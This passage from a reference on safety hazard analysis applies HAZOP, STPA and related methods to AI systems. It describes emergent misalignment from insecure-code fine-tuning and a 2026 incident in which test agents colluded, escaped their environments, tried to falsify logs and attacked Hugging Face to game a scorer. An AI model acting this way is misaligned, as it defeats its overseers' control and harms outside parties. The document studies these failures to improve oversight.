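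They chose an agent with a narrow task because they consider it difficult to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. The image researchers solved the same problem by analysing a single storyboard.

### A coding agent inside an AI developer

A coding agent has a much wider task. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed an agent that writes software inside a company developing advanced AI. They were concerned that people might become unable to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They cite Simon Mylius (2025), who applied STPA to an arrangement for overseeing AI systems.

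The company is a composite, which Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from developers' public documents and assumptions of their own. Its control diagram has three controllers. The safety and security oversight team can stop the agent or replace its output. A software engineer gives the agent instructions, changes its permissions and can also stop it. The agent is the third controller, because it changes the company's code. The analysts identified eight hazards:

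- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- The company adopts the agent's work without effective independent checks.
- Automated filters alone determine which important monitoring data people see.
- The safeguards do not match the agent's abilities or independence.
- The agent receives a problem beyond the range for which the company has validated it.
- The agent works faster than the overseers can detect problems and intervene.
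- The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to evaluate it.
- Other systems depend on the agent's work in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

Applying the four prompts to the diagram's seven commands produced 22 unsafe control actions. None came from the prompt about commands that last too long or end too soon. A permission that outlasts its task would fit that prompt, but the analysts recorded it as a failure to change the permission.

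### A stop command that comes too late

In one of the 22 entries, the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. Carlucci and colleagues highlight two causes. The company's decision procedure may delay the team after it recognises the problem, or a warning in the monitoring system may reach the team late or not at all.

Suppose an agent makes one change every two minutes. A warning takes 20 minutes to reach the oversight team, and approval to stop the agent takes another 10. The agent makes 15 changes in those 30 minutes. Halving the approval time would prevent only two or three of them, so the company would do better to speed up the warning. It could also slow the agent down or hold back its changes until the overseers catch up. Carlucci and colleagues include both remedies in their safety constraints.

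This prompt also applied to the pump in the tank, and it leads to equally practical questions here. But "the team stops the agent too late" is still general, because it doesn't identify the harmful output or the part of the monitoring system that was slow. A language model had drafted about 250 more specific scenarios, but the analysts found these too detailed for such a simple diagram and merged them into about 30 general types.

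The hazards linked to the late stop also show how much the analysis depends on judgement. The worksheet links the late stop to excessive permissions, missing checks and mismatched safeguards, but not to the agent working faster than the overseers can intervene, which seems the closest match. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably draw a different diagram and list different hazards.

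### What two companion methods added

Carlucci and colleagues also used two methods related to STPA. In System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts look for missing responsibilities and feedback in a written description of how an organisation intends to control a system. Carlucci and colleagues compiled their description from current law and the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

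Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents name someone who can expand an AI system's use, but they describe a power to pause or restrict it without naming who holds it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a company may have assigned the job without publishing this, so the finding is about what outsiders can verify.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm when nothing has failed. One result was that several safeguards could weaken together. A company under pressure to work faster might grant more exceptions, remove alarms that rarely find anything and leave its review staff unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision could be reasonable on its own. Another result was that a new model could change the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring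 was still set up for the old one.

Neither result fits easily in a list of unsafe commands, so FRAM probably added something. The analysts had to adapt it somewhat, because it normally assumes that machine behavior varies little. It is also meant for observing how people really work, but the analysts had only documents about how they are supposed to work.

### Why the analysts set HAZOP and FMEA aside

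Carlucci and colleagues considered HAZOP and FMEA but used neither. They argue that HAZOP needs well-defined parts with a clear design intent and does not suit a system in which something may work against the controls. They also argue that FMEA lists the failures of individual components and is less suited to harm that arises from interactions.

The objection about design intent is strong, because a company may give its agent an instruction as broad as "improve this program", and an analyst can't easily list the ways of departing from it. The other two objections are weaker. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent that worked against its controls would be outside its scope. And FMEA analysts can find some problems in interactions, as Lutz and Woodhouse did on spacecraft.

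A HAZOP team could also have found the late stop command. The oversight team's design intent is clear even if the agent's isn't, and SHARD's guideword "late" applies directly to both the warning and the command. Carlucci and colleagues rejected HAZOP and FMEA on principle without trying them, so their study can't show what either method would have missed.

They also did not check any of their findings against operational data. They say they have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice, and they decline to rank them by severity or likelihood. A developer could do both with its own records. Outsiders have much less data, but they can compare the analysis with the incidents that AI developers disclosed later in 2026.

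### What developers are required to do

A duty to assess a risk is different from a duty to search for hazards that nobody has listed. A developer can test a model for each known risk without asking, for example, what would happen if a warning arrived late.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers evaluate and reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks. Carlucci and colleagues find that neither defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight. They also report that general-purpose AI does not yet have an established risk-management standard.

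The EU code comes closest to requiring a structured search. Its safety and security chapter commits the companies that sign it to follow a structured process for identifying systemic risks and to write scenarios for each one. But it does not require HAZOP, FMEA, STPA or any other method that applies prompts to every part of a system, so a company could probably comply by working from a list of risk types, much as OpenAI did with Codex.

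The developers' own frameworks concentrate on the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie security requirements to how capable a model is, and Carlucci and colleagues describe testing the model as the dominant approach in the industry. They describe no requirement in these frameworks to examine each command and warning in the surrounding organisation, though developers may do this internally.

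Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers add such an analysis to their tests of models. They also want regulators to consider requiring regular figures on how well the controls work, with sensitive details going only to an auditor. One suggested figure is the time between an alert and an intervention, which would show whether a stop command is likely to arrive in time.

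## Two AI failures tested against the prompts

Hazard analyses of AI systems are too recent for anyone to have followed one for years and counted the failures it missed. Two well-documented failures allow a rougher check. In 2025, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers on subjects other than code. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

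The two comparisons below are original to this reference and were made in hindsight. They can show what a prompt suggests, but not that an analyst would have pursued it.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Betley and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026) fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The training set had 6,000 examples, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). After fine-tuning, the models praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

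By later accounts, OpenAI's model GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on questions that Betley and colleagues selected, but only 5.7% of the time on questions they fixed in advance. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave misaligned answers 4–5% of the time on both sets. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the original test had only eight questions. The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

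Betley and colleagues also trained models on other examples to find out what caused the effect.

| Training examples | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no reason given | Harmful answers |
| Secure code | No such effect |
| The same insecure code, requested for a security course | The effect largely disappears |
| Examples of accepting harmful requests ("jailbreaking") | Little or no effect, depending on the questions |

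The security course is the most informative comparison because the code is nearly identical and only the request differs, so the flaws alone don't produce the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions.

The last row is less clear. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the work, reports no misalignment in the jailbroken model. But that model's misalignment rate on the questions fixed in advance was reportedly 5.2%, almost the same as for the model trained on insecure code.

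Later work has found the effect in many other models, though its size varies widely. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In those experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

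### What researchers had expected

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to the announcement that Boing Boing (2025) quotes. The survey was apparently small (Evans called it "this little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours), so it can't support precise claims about the field.

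The survey is still unusually relevant to hazard analysis. A HAZOP team has to think of scenarios itself, but the respondents were given this one and didn't expect it. A team that had thought of it in 2024 might well have dropped it for lack of a plausible cause.

When the results came out, several people said online that they had expected them. Evans replied by pointing to the survey, and Mowshowitz thinks most of these people misremembered what they had believed. Some may have correctly remembered a vaguer belief, such as that training can have strange side effects, without having expected a model that writes bad code to praise Hitler.

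### Competing explanations

One possible explanation for the effect is that a language model learns from its original training data to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and that training on the insecure code brings out a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports experiments that support this. It identifies a pattern of internal activity, shared by four unrelated subjects, that was already present before fine-tuning. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

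A related account is that behaving badly in general is easier for a model to learn than behaving badly only in code. Training adjusts the model until it reproduces the examples well. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the view that general bad behaviour is the more stable solution and fits the examples better. Evans has suggested that the examples push the model towards malice in code while nothing pushes it to stay well-behaved elsewhere.

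Li and colleagues dispute the idea of an evil character. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close a model's internal activity on each of 822 test requests was to its activity on the training examples. After the fine-tuning, the requests closest to the examples tended to draw the most harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set, where −1 would mean that distance perfectly predicted the order of the requests by harm. For the same models without the fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

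The figure probably overstates how well the method would predict a single answer. Li and colleagues report the result from each model's best-performing layer and average the harm scores over groups of up to 20 requests. They also chose requests that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its score afterwards.

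The format of the examples also affects misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

These findings may be compatible, because distance predicts where a model will misbehave and the idea of a malicious character describes what it will do there. But Li and colleagues have evidence against a single shared pattern. In one model, removing the internal pattern associated with training on insecure code made a version trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open, partly because each group has used different models and training sets. The best current explanation is probably that fine-tuning strengthens harmful behaviour the model had already learned, most of all on requests that resemble the new examples.

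### Guidewords for fine-tuning

An analyst in 2024 could have written the design intent as "fine-tuning teaches the intended skill", where the skill is writing insecure code. The table applies six HAZOP guidewords to that intent.

| Guideword | Deviation | Test it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No | The model learns nothing | Check its code for flaws |
| More | It adds flaws even when the user asks for secure code | Ask for secure code |
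| Part of | It adds only one type of flaw | Count the types |
| As well as | It learns something else too | Depends on what the "something" is |
| Reverse | Its code becomes more secure | Compare the code before and after |
| Other than | It copies the layout of the examples but not the flaws | Check its code for flaws |

"As well as" is the right guideword, but it is the only one in the table without a test. The analyst has to supply the "something", and there are many possibilities. The model might forget facts, answer ordinary questions in code, write worse English or refuse fewer harmful requests.

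An analyst who knew the field would probably have chosen to test the model's refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that earlier work had shown fine-tuning can make a model accept harmful requests it used to decline. The analyst would then have sent the model harmful requests and counted how many it refused. This would have been the wrong test, because emergent misalignment appears when people ask harmless questions.

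A less informed analyst, with no idea what "something else" could be, might have done better by asking the model a wide range of everyday questions before and after fine-tuning and reading the answers. At a misalignment rate of 20%, ten answers would include at least one misaligned answer 89% of the time. At 5.7%, about 50 answers would give a 95% chance of finding one. The test takes little effort, and it would have worked without anyone foreseeing the result.

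It would have worked only if somebody read the answers or scored them for harm. Developers who compared the two models on a mathematics test, for example, would at most have seen a change in the scores. Li and colleagues say that Betley's team discovered the effect by accident, so even that team was not searching systematically for side effects.

The guidewords also do little to explain why the security course made a difference. An analyst who applied them to the code would get the same deviations for both training sets, because the code is the same. "Part of" works better when applied to the whole conversation, because the analyst can then notice that the request is missing the user's reason for wanting insecure code. But before the experiment, almost nobody had grounds for thinking that a missing reason could affect what a model says about dictators.

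The guideword "as well as" could therefore have justified the right test, but an analyst using it would probably have run a different one. It does not imply that training on flawed code would make a model hostile on other subjects. An analyst could have used Li and colleagues' distances to predict which requests the training would affect most, but not that it would make the model malicious.

### The attack on Hugging Face

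Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with Redwood Research to investigate the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents then found a way to contact each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face because they thought it would help the group, although they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

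Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. The agents were looking for a way to pass anyway, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check.

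OpenAI had several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin to leave each other notes on a shared internal service, and an internal team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test and advise that stopping the run isn't necessary |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloads the service. OpenAI finds that they have taken control of it, takes it offline and adds restrictions |
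| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and agents find new ways to communicate and to reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to link the attack to its agents and stop the tests |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice the signs and to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response.

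Neither report is a complete account. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information. The team relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and could not run the main model involved. The reports also seem to conflict on whether agents succeeded in falsifying records of their own actions. METR found successful small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, while OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors.

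### The June analysis beside the July attack

Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis in June 2026, before the attack, so the attack can't have influenced it. But choosing which entries to match with which events still relies on hindsight.

| Feature of the incident | Closest entry in the June analysis | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Supposedly isolated agents made contact | None among the hazards or unsafe control actions | The background description mentions the risk |
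| Agents acted outside their task | The agent executes commands that exceed the scope of its task | Well, but in general terms |
| OpenAI stopped the agents late | The oversight team stops the agent too late | Well, but in general terms |
| Agents tried to falsify records | False feedback misleads a controller | Fairly well |
| Many tasks were impossible | The task is beyond the range for which the company has validated the agent | Loosely |

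The entry about exceeding the scope of a task is close to what happened, and it came from one of STPA's four prompts. But it doesn't identify a target, a motive or a route, so an engineer could do little with it beyond limiting the agent's permissions. OpenAI already had such limits, and the agents got past them.

The match on late detection covers two different mistakes. In July, the warning was late. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the new test came about 11 days after the agents' first messages in it. On 27 June, people investigated a warning and decided to let the run continue. In STPA's terms, the stop command was missing, although the feedback was good enough to justify one. Carlucci and colleagues describe a cause that seems to fit, in which a controller sees the behaviour accurately but its idea of a threat doesn't cover that kind of harm. OpenAI writes that the significance of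 the agents' contact was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

A developer that had taken the June list seriously might have asked who could stop a test, how quickly, and on what evidence. OpenAI has since adopted rules that address such questions. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight, about a system it expanded after learning what to look for.

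The coding agent in the June analysis also works under a layered monitoring system, in which a person reviews a suspicious case about 30 minutes after it occurs. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on this sort of internal coding more than on research tests, so the July agents were working where some of the controls on the June diagram were weak or absent.

The list of losses had a gap as well. All six are losses to the developer, such as loss of intellectual property, reputation or control over its own code. Carlucci and colleagues excluded harm to society to keep the analysis manageable. A break-in at another company would therefore appear only as damage to the developer's reputation or legal standing. That gave the analysts little reason to ask whom else an agent could reach.

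### What a diagram with one agent cannot show

The control diagram in the June analysis has a single box for the agent, so it has no arrow for messages between agents. An analyst working through the arrows therefore never asks when such a message would be unsafe.

The risk was already known. In describing how AI companies control their agents, Carlucci and colleagues wrote that developers recognise the danger that models will discover unmonitored channels and that agents will communicate to get around restrictions on individual agents. They also noted that at least one company deliberately lets parallel agents in separate environments share their findings. This information was in an appendix but not in the diagram, so the prompts were never applied to it.

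An analyst who leaves out the other agents misses more than the arrow. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones, so a company that bases its safeguards on what one agent can do may underestimate what 1,200 can do together. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the rest. An analyst who pictures a single agent trying to pass a test would have no reason to expect this.

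The stop command also works differently with many agents. On the June diagram, it ends one copy of the model. On 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended, for reasons METR could not determine, and the attack on Hugging Face slowed. A week later, agents in a separate run, using a different model, regained control of the shared service with material that earlier agents had left there. Stopping every agent in the first run would not have removed that material.

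A better diagram would need only two agents and the shared service, not 1,200 boxes. The service's design intent is to deliver software to each agent. Applying "as well as" to that intent gives the deviation "it delivers something else too". With both agents on the diagram, a message from one to the other is an obvious candidate. Identifying it is much easier than guessing what else fine-tuning might teach, because a shared service can carry only a few kinds of thing between the boxes connected to it.

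The analyst would still have to include the right service. A large company has many services, and agents could leave notes in most of them. Applying seven guidewords to 20 services would give 140 questions, which a team could work through in a day or two.

The prompt "no" is also useful, and it can be applied to a single agent. The intent of the test is that an agent solves its task legitimately. Applying "no" to this gives "the task has no solution", which was a realistic possibility because the test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. The team could then have asked what a very persistent agent would do after days without success. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them work. An analyst who wrote "the agent looks for another way to get a pass, and keeps looking until it leaves its environment" would have anticipated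 most of the scenario, except the other agents and Hugging Face.

### What a fair advance test would need

A fair test would be relatively easy to arrange for fine-tuning, because researchers don't have to wait for an accident. They could design 30 new training sets and describe them to several teams before anyone trained a model on them. Some teams would use guidewords, and others would work for the same number of hours without them. Another group could rank test questions by Li and colleagues' distances. Every team would submit dated predictions, each specifying a change in behaviour and a test to detect it. Other people would then train the models and measure the results.

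*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* provides part of what such a test needs. It measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and compares each harmful training set with a harmless counterpart. With 30 training sets, this would give 240 results to predict. A team that predicted all eight kinds every time would never miss one of them, so the scoring would also have to count false alarms. Someone should also read a sample of the answers without a list of behaviours to look for, because the eight measures cannot detect other kinds.

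Agents are harder to test because teams inside AI companies would need to analyse the real controls and seal their scenarios before the next incidents occurred. They could not use the Hugging Face attack, since everyone in the field has heard of it. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used would decide whether each scenario matched an incident in enough detail for an engineer to have acted on it.

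There may be enough incidents to make this worthwhile. METR has documented 44 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But 44 is a small sample. If guidewords doubled the share of incidents that a team had described, from 20% to 40%, a comparison over 44 incidents would find a statistically significant difference only about half the time.

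A company that reads a good scenario will also try to prevent the incident it describes, and if it succeeds, the scenario can't be counted as a correct prediction. Engineers could solve this by checking whether each scenario was possible in the real system before they changed anything, and recording the result. For the shared service, they could have placed two harmless test programs in separate environments and checked whether one could leave a note for the other.

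## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. Its "Identified in advance" column lists only what somebody wrote down before the failure or before the system went into use.

| Case | System model | Prompts | Identified in advance | Missed | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish distillation unit | Drawings, then operating steps | HAZOP deviations, then operator errors | 99% of the hazards visible on the drawings | About 20 hazards visible only in the finished plant | Fairly good: a count at each stage, but for one small plant and by its own team |
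| Spacecraft software | Written requirements | Eight failure modes and a backward search | Four significant requirements issues | Unknown | Moderate: real projects, but no comparison with later malfunctions |
| Road closures on Google Maps | Part of a control diagram | STPA | Seven design flaws | Unknown | Moderate: specific scenarios before launch, but only Google's own account |
| Boeing 737 MAX | List of aircraft functions | Functional failures | Unwanted MCAS movement up to its limit | A bad sensor, repeated commands and several alarms in combination | Strong: several official investigations |
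| Machine vision | Path of light from source to algorithm | 17 guidewords | 947 entries, many of them absent from test images | Unknown | Moderate: measured effects, but no search for errors with unlisted causes |
| Text-to-image product | Filters, teams and an artist | FMEA and STPA | A language filter that may remove new slang | Which images the model gets wrong | Weak: no check on a real filter |
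| AI coding agent | Control diagram with one agent | STPA | A late stop command and an agent exceeding its task, both in general terms | Contact between agents; harm to outsiders | Weak: a comparison with one incident, in hindsight |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | None | None | Nothing | Harmful answers on other subjects | Weak: guidewords tried only in hindsight |

Many of the gaps came from details missing from the system model. The Danish drawings did not show which way the drain cocks pointed, and the diagram of the coding agent did not include a second agent. The 737 MAX is different, because Boeing had listed the deviation but misjudged how pilots would cope with it. Extra guidewords would not have closed any of these gaps.

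Only the Danish team counted both what its prompts found and what they missed. The evidence is weakest for generative models and agents.

### Why full coverage is cheap

Primatech claims that the standard guidewords can produce any conceivable deviation, and calls this the power of HAZOP. The claim is logically correct, because "other than" covers any departure from the designers' intent that the narrower guidewords miss. But that doesn't show the guidewords are useful, since a list containing only the word "wrong" would cover just as much, and nobody would expect it to help.

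A broad prompt such as "other than" hardly narrows the search. If 1,000 things could go wrong with a part and 700 of them fall under "other than", the team still has 700 candidates. The prompt is useful because it makes the team examine a part it would otherwise have passed over.

The rest has to come from what the team knows. In Primatech's example, "as well as flow" has no specific meaning until someone asks what else can happen while a liquid flows through a pipe. The liquid might foam, or it might polymerise, which means that small molecules called monomers join into long chains that may block the pipe. The team will think of polymerisation only if someone knows that the liquid is a monomer and that monomers behave this way. Primatech therefore wants a chemistry expert on any team that has to identify such reactions.

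Primatech also warns that a team will miss scenarios if it doesn't define the design intent fully. It says teams often just pick parameters from a checklist. If nobody lists "composition" as a parameter, the team may never ask about contamination.

Software can guarantee that analysts consider every category. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe control action. A language model must fill each slot with either an unsafe control action or a reason why there isn't one. But the model also writes the list of controllers and commands, and nothing guarantees that this list is complete. A controller that the model leaves out gets no slots.

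### What narrower categories gain and lose

The pipe example can be made steadily more specific.

| Prompt | What the team still has to work out | What the prompt leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | Everything | Nothing |
| "As well as" flow | What else could happen in the pipe | Blockages, leaks and reverse flow from other causes |
| A chemical reaction in the pipe | Which substances could react | Foaming |
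| The monomer polymerises in the pipe | At what temperature, and how fast | Every other reaction |

The question in each row is easier than the one above it. An engineer could probably answer the last question from a data sheet. But a team with only the last row would never ask about foaming, so it would need many such rows, and somebody would have to think of each one.

In practice, many narrow categories come from failures that have already happened, as with "intermittent" after the death in Tempe. Such categories are close to checklist items.

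The most useful prompts in these cases fall between very broad and very narrow. "Late" applies to almost any message or command, yet it is specific enough that the analyst knows what to measure. "Temporal periodic" can lead an engineer who knows cameras to think of flickering lights. Both prompts describe a way a whole class of systems can go wrong, so they don't depend on one past accident.

More categories also mean more work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They warn of exponential growth, but their figures give 16 loss scenarios per command, so the work grows in proportion to the number of commands.

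### Networks without a stated intent

All these prompts describe deviations from a purpose that somebody chose, whether for a pipe, a requirement or a command. The inner parts of a trained network have no such purpose, because training sets their values and no engineer decides what each one is for. This is probably the most serious objection to using the methods on learned systems.

The cases also differ because developers replace AI models often, so an analysis may describe a model no longer in use. An AI agent may also search for routes that its designers did not model, which a pipe does not do.

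Qi and colleagues applied guidewords to the parts of a neural network. In networks with up to five layers, they treated each layer as a separate part. In larger networks, they grouped layers into blocks such as "feature extracting". One entry lists "imprecise extracting" as the deviation, wrong outputs as the result, too few layers as the cause and adding layers as the remedy. An analyst could write the same entry for almost any network that makes mistakes.

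Researchers may be able to work out afterwards what some of a model's inner parts do, as with the internal pattern linked to emergent misalignment. An analyst could then sensibly ask what "more" of that pattern would do, but might still not know what the pattern should do.

An agent's ability to search also makes an incomplete list of hazards less valuable. Suppose there are 100 possible ways out of a test environment, and engineers find and close 95 of them. A random fault that affects one of the 100 has a 5% chance of hitting an open one. An agent that tries 20 different routes at random has a 68% chance of finding a way out, and an agent with enough time to try all 100 is certain to find one.

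### Analysing what surrounds the network

Analysts can work around the missing intent by examining the parts of the system whose purpose people did state, such as its boundary. An engineer can specify which addresses an agent may contact and which files it may change without knowing what happens inside the neural network. The rule about private details in the calendar assistant's emails is an example.

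Working at the boundary also helps with agents that search for routes, because there are fewer connections than ways of using them. But the engineers have to find every connection, including those that look harmless. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had contacted each other through an ordinary internal service.

The steps that produce a network have a stated purpose too. Qi and colleagues analyse data collection, labelling, preparation, training settings and deployment, and adapt the guidewords to them. "Less" means too little data instead of too little water. In one practical entry, someone cleans only part of the data, which leaves values outside the correct range, and the remedy is a consistency check. The same approach would have been hard to use to anticipate the result of the insecure-code experiment, because the data contained exactly what the researchers had chosen.

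The people and programs that control a model may stay in place when the model changes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to hazard-analysis tools like its own, treating the language model as one of several controllers, which also include the automatic checks, the gate that releases reports and the engineer on call. One hazard is that two analyses come from different versions of the model without anyone noticing, and the remedy is to record the version with every run. The company can't use this record to predict how a new version will behave, but can use it to see when an old analysis is out of date.

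All of this works better for a model's actions than for its words. Engineers can block an agent's connection to an outside server, but a model that praises dictators uses the same output channel as one that gives helpful answers, so somebody still has to judge what it writes.

### Estimating what two teams missed

Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. They can also estimate how many hazards remain by comparing the lists of two teams that worked separately. The method comes from biology, where researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many of a second catch have marks.

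Suppose Team A finds 40 hazards and Team B finds 30, and 20 of these are on both lists.

| | Team B found it | Team B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Team A found it | 20 | 20 |
| Team A missed it | 10 | Unknown |

Team B found 20 of Team A's 40 hazards, or half. If Team B also found half of all the hazards, the total is about twice its 30, or 60. The two teams found 50 different hazards between them, so about 10 remain to be found. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number of hazards both teams found (40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60).

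El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, compared several such formulas in simulated software inspections. Chapman's version, which adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end, worked best for two inspectors and gives 59.5 here. However, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) sets the minimum at four inspectors.

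In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) applied the simpler formula to two companies competing for a British defence contract. Both companies worked from the same requirements and used HAZOP, checklists and past experience. Independent safety auditors compared the companies' hazard lists twice.

| Stage | Company 1 | Company 2 | Shared | Different hazards found | Estimated total |
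|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

On these figures, about 20 hazards were still unfound midway and only about one at the end. Some of the improvement came from the customer dropping several optional features, which made the project smaller. Without those features, the midway estimate was 67.5 hazards, of which 56 had been found.

The auditors also had to judge which hazards matched. One company's "human error" corresponded to three entries on the other's list, including inadequate training. If they had accepted 30 matches midway instead of 22, the estimate would have been about 61 instead of 84.

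The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Suppose Teams A and B are studying a system with 100 hazards, 40 of which don't appear on the drawings that both teams use. Of the other 60, Team A finds 40 and Team B finds 30, including 20 that both find. These are the same numbers as before, so the estimate is still 60. Since the teams have found 50 hazards between them, the estimate implies that they missed 10. They have actually missed 50, and they couldn't tell this from their lists.

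Teams with similar training, drawings and prompts probably miss many of the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if one team studies the equipment and the other studies the operating steps, because they may share very few hazards even if both are thorough. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* notes that these methods tend to produce extreme overestimates and underestimates. A small overlap is still a good reason to keep looking, but a large overlap is weak evidence that few hazards remain.

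### Language models as analysts

A language model could be a cheap second team. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same plant drawing and had each write a HAZOP worksheet. The results scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, and the cheapest worksheet cost about one cent, but only 19–37% of the scenarios were valid. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, so at most about 13 of them were valid. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

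Results for STPA are also mixed. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier trials in which at most about half of the models' output was correct. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM without help. Neither model used systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier answers.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, with a collection of 3,000 industrial cases in which a car produces unintended drive force. The models usually identified the people at risk, but scored no more than about 0.2 out of 1 for explaining how the accident would happen. The low scores may be partly due to the marking. The researchers criticise one answer for leaving out a downhill slope, but the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope.

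The models also had to rate the risk in each case. The best scored 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and every risk class counts equally. A simple set of hand-written rules scored 0.171, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and instructions. When the researchers told the models to write out their reasoning, the models dismissed real risks more often. The share of cases that experts had placed in a safety class but the models judged to need no special safety measures rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

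The models were especially poor at judging whether a driver could avoid the accident. In one example, a model overestimated the danger to someone crossing 33 metres ahead of a car already slowing down. Boeing, by contrast, overestimated pilots' ability to avoid an accident.

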